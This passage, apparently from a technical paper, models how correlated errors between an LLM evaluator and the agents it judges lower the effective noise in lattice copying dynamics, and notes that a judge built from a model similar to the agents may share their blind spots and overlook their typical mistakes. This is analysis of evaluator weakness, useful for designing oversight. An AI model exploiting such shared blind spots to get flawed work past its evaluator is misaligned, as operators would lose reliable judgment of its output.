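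K_eff = √(K² + πσ²(1 − c)).

In Perc's best case, the effective K falls from 0.37 with independent errors to 0.27 when c is 0.5 and to 0.15 when c is 0.9. An operator who measured only the size of the evaluator's errors would therefore greatly overestimate the noise that affects copying.

High values of c are plausible when neighbouring agents use the same model and submit similar work, since a judge that misses a flaw in one submission may well miss it in the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, as do more accurate models. An evaluator built from a model similar to the agents' may therefore overlook their typical mistakes.

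An operator who wants the kind of noise the lattice models assume would probably have to add it by drawing a new random error for each agent at each comparison.
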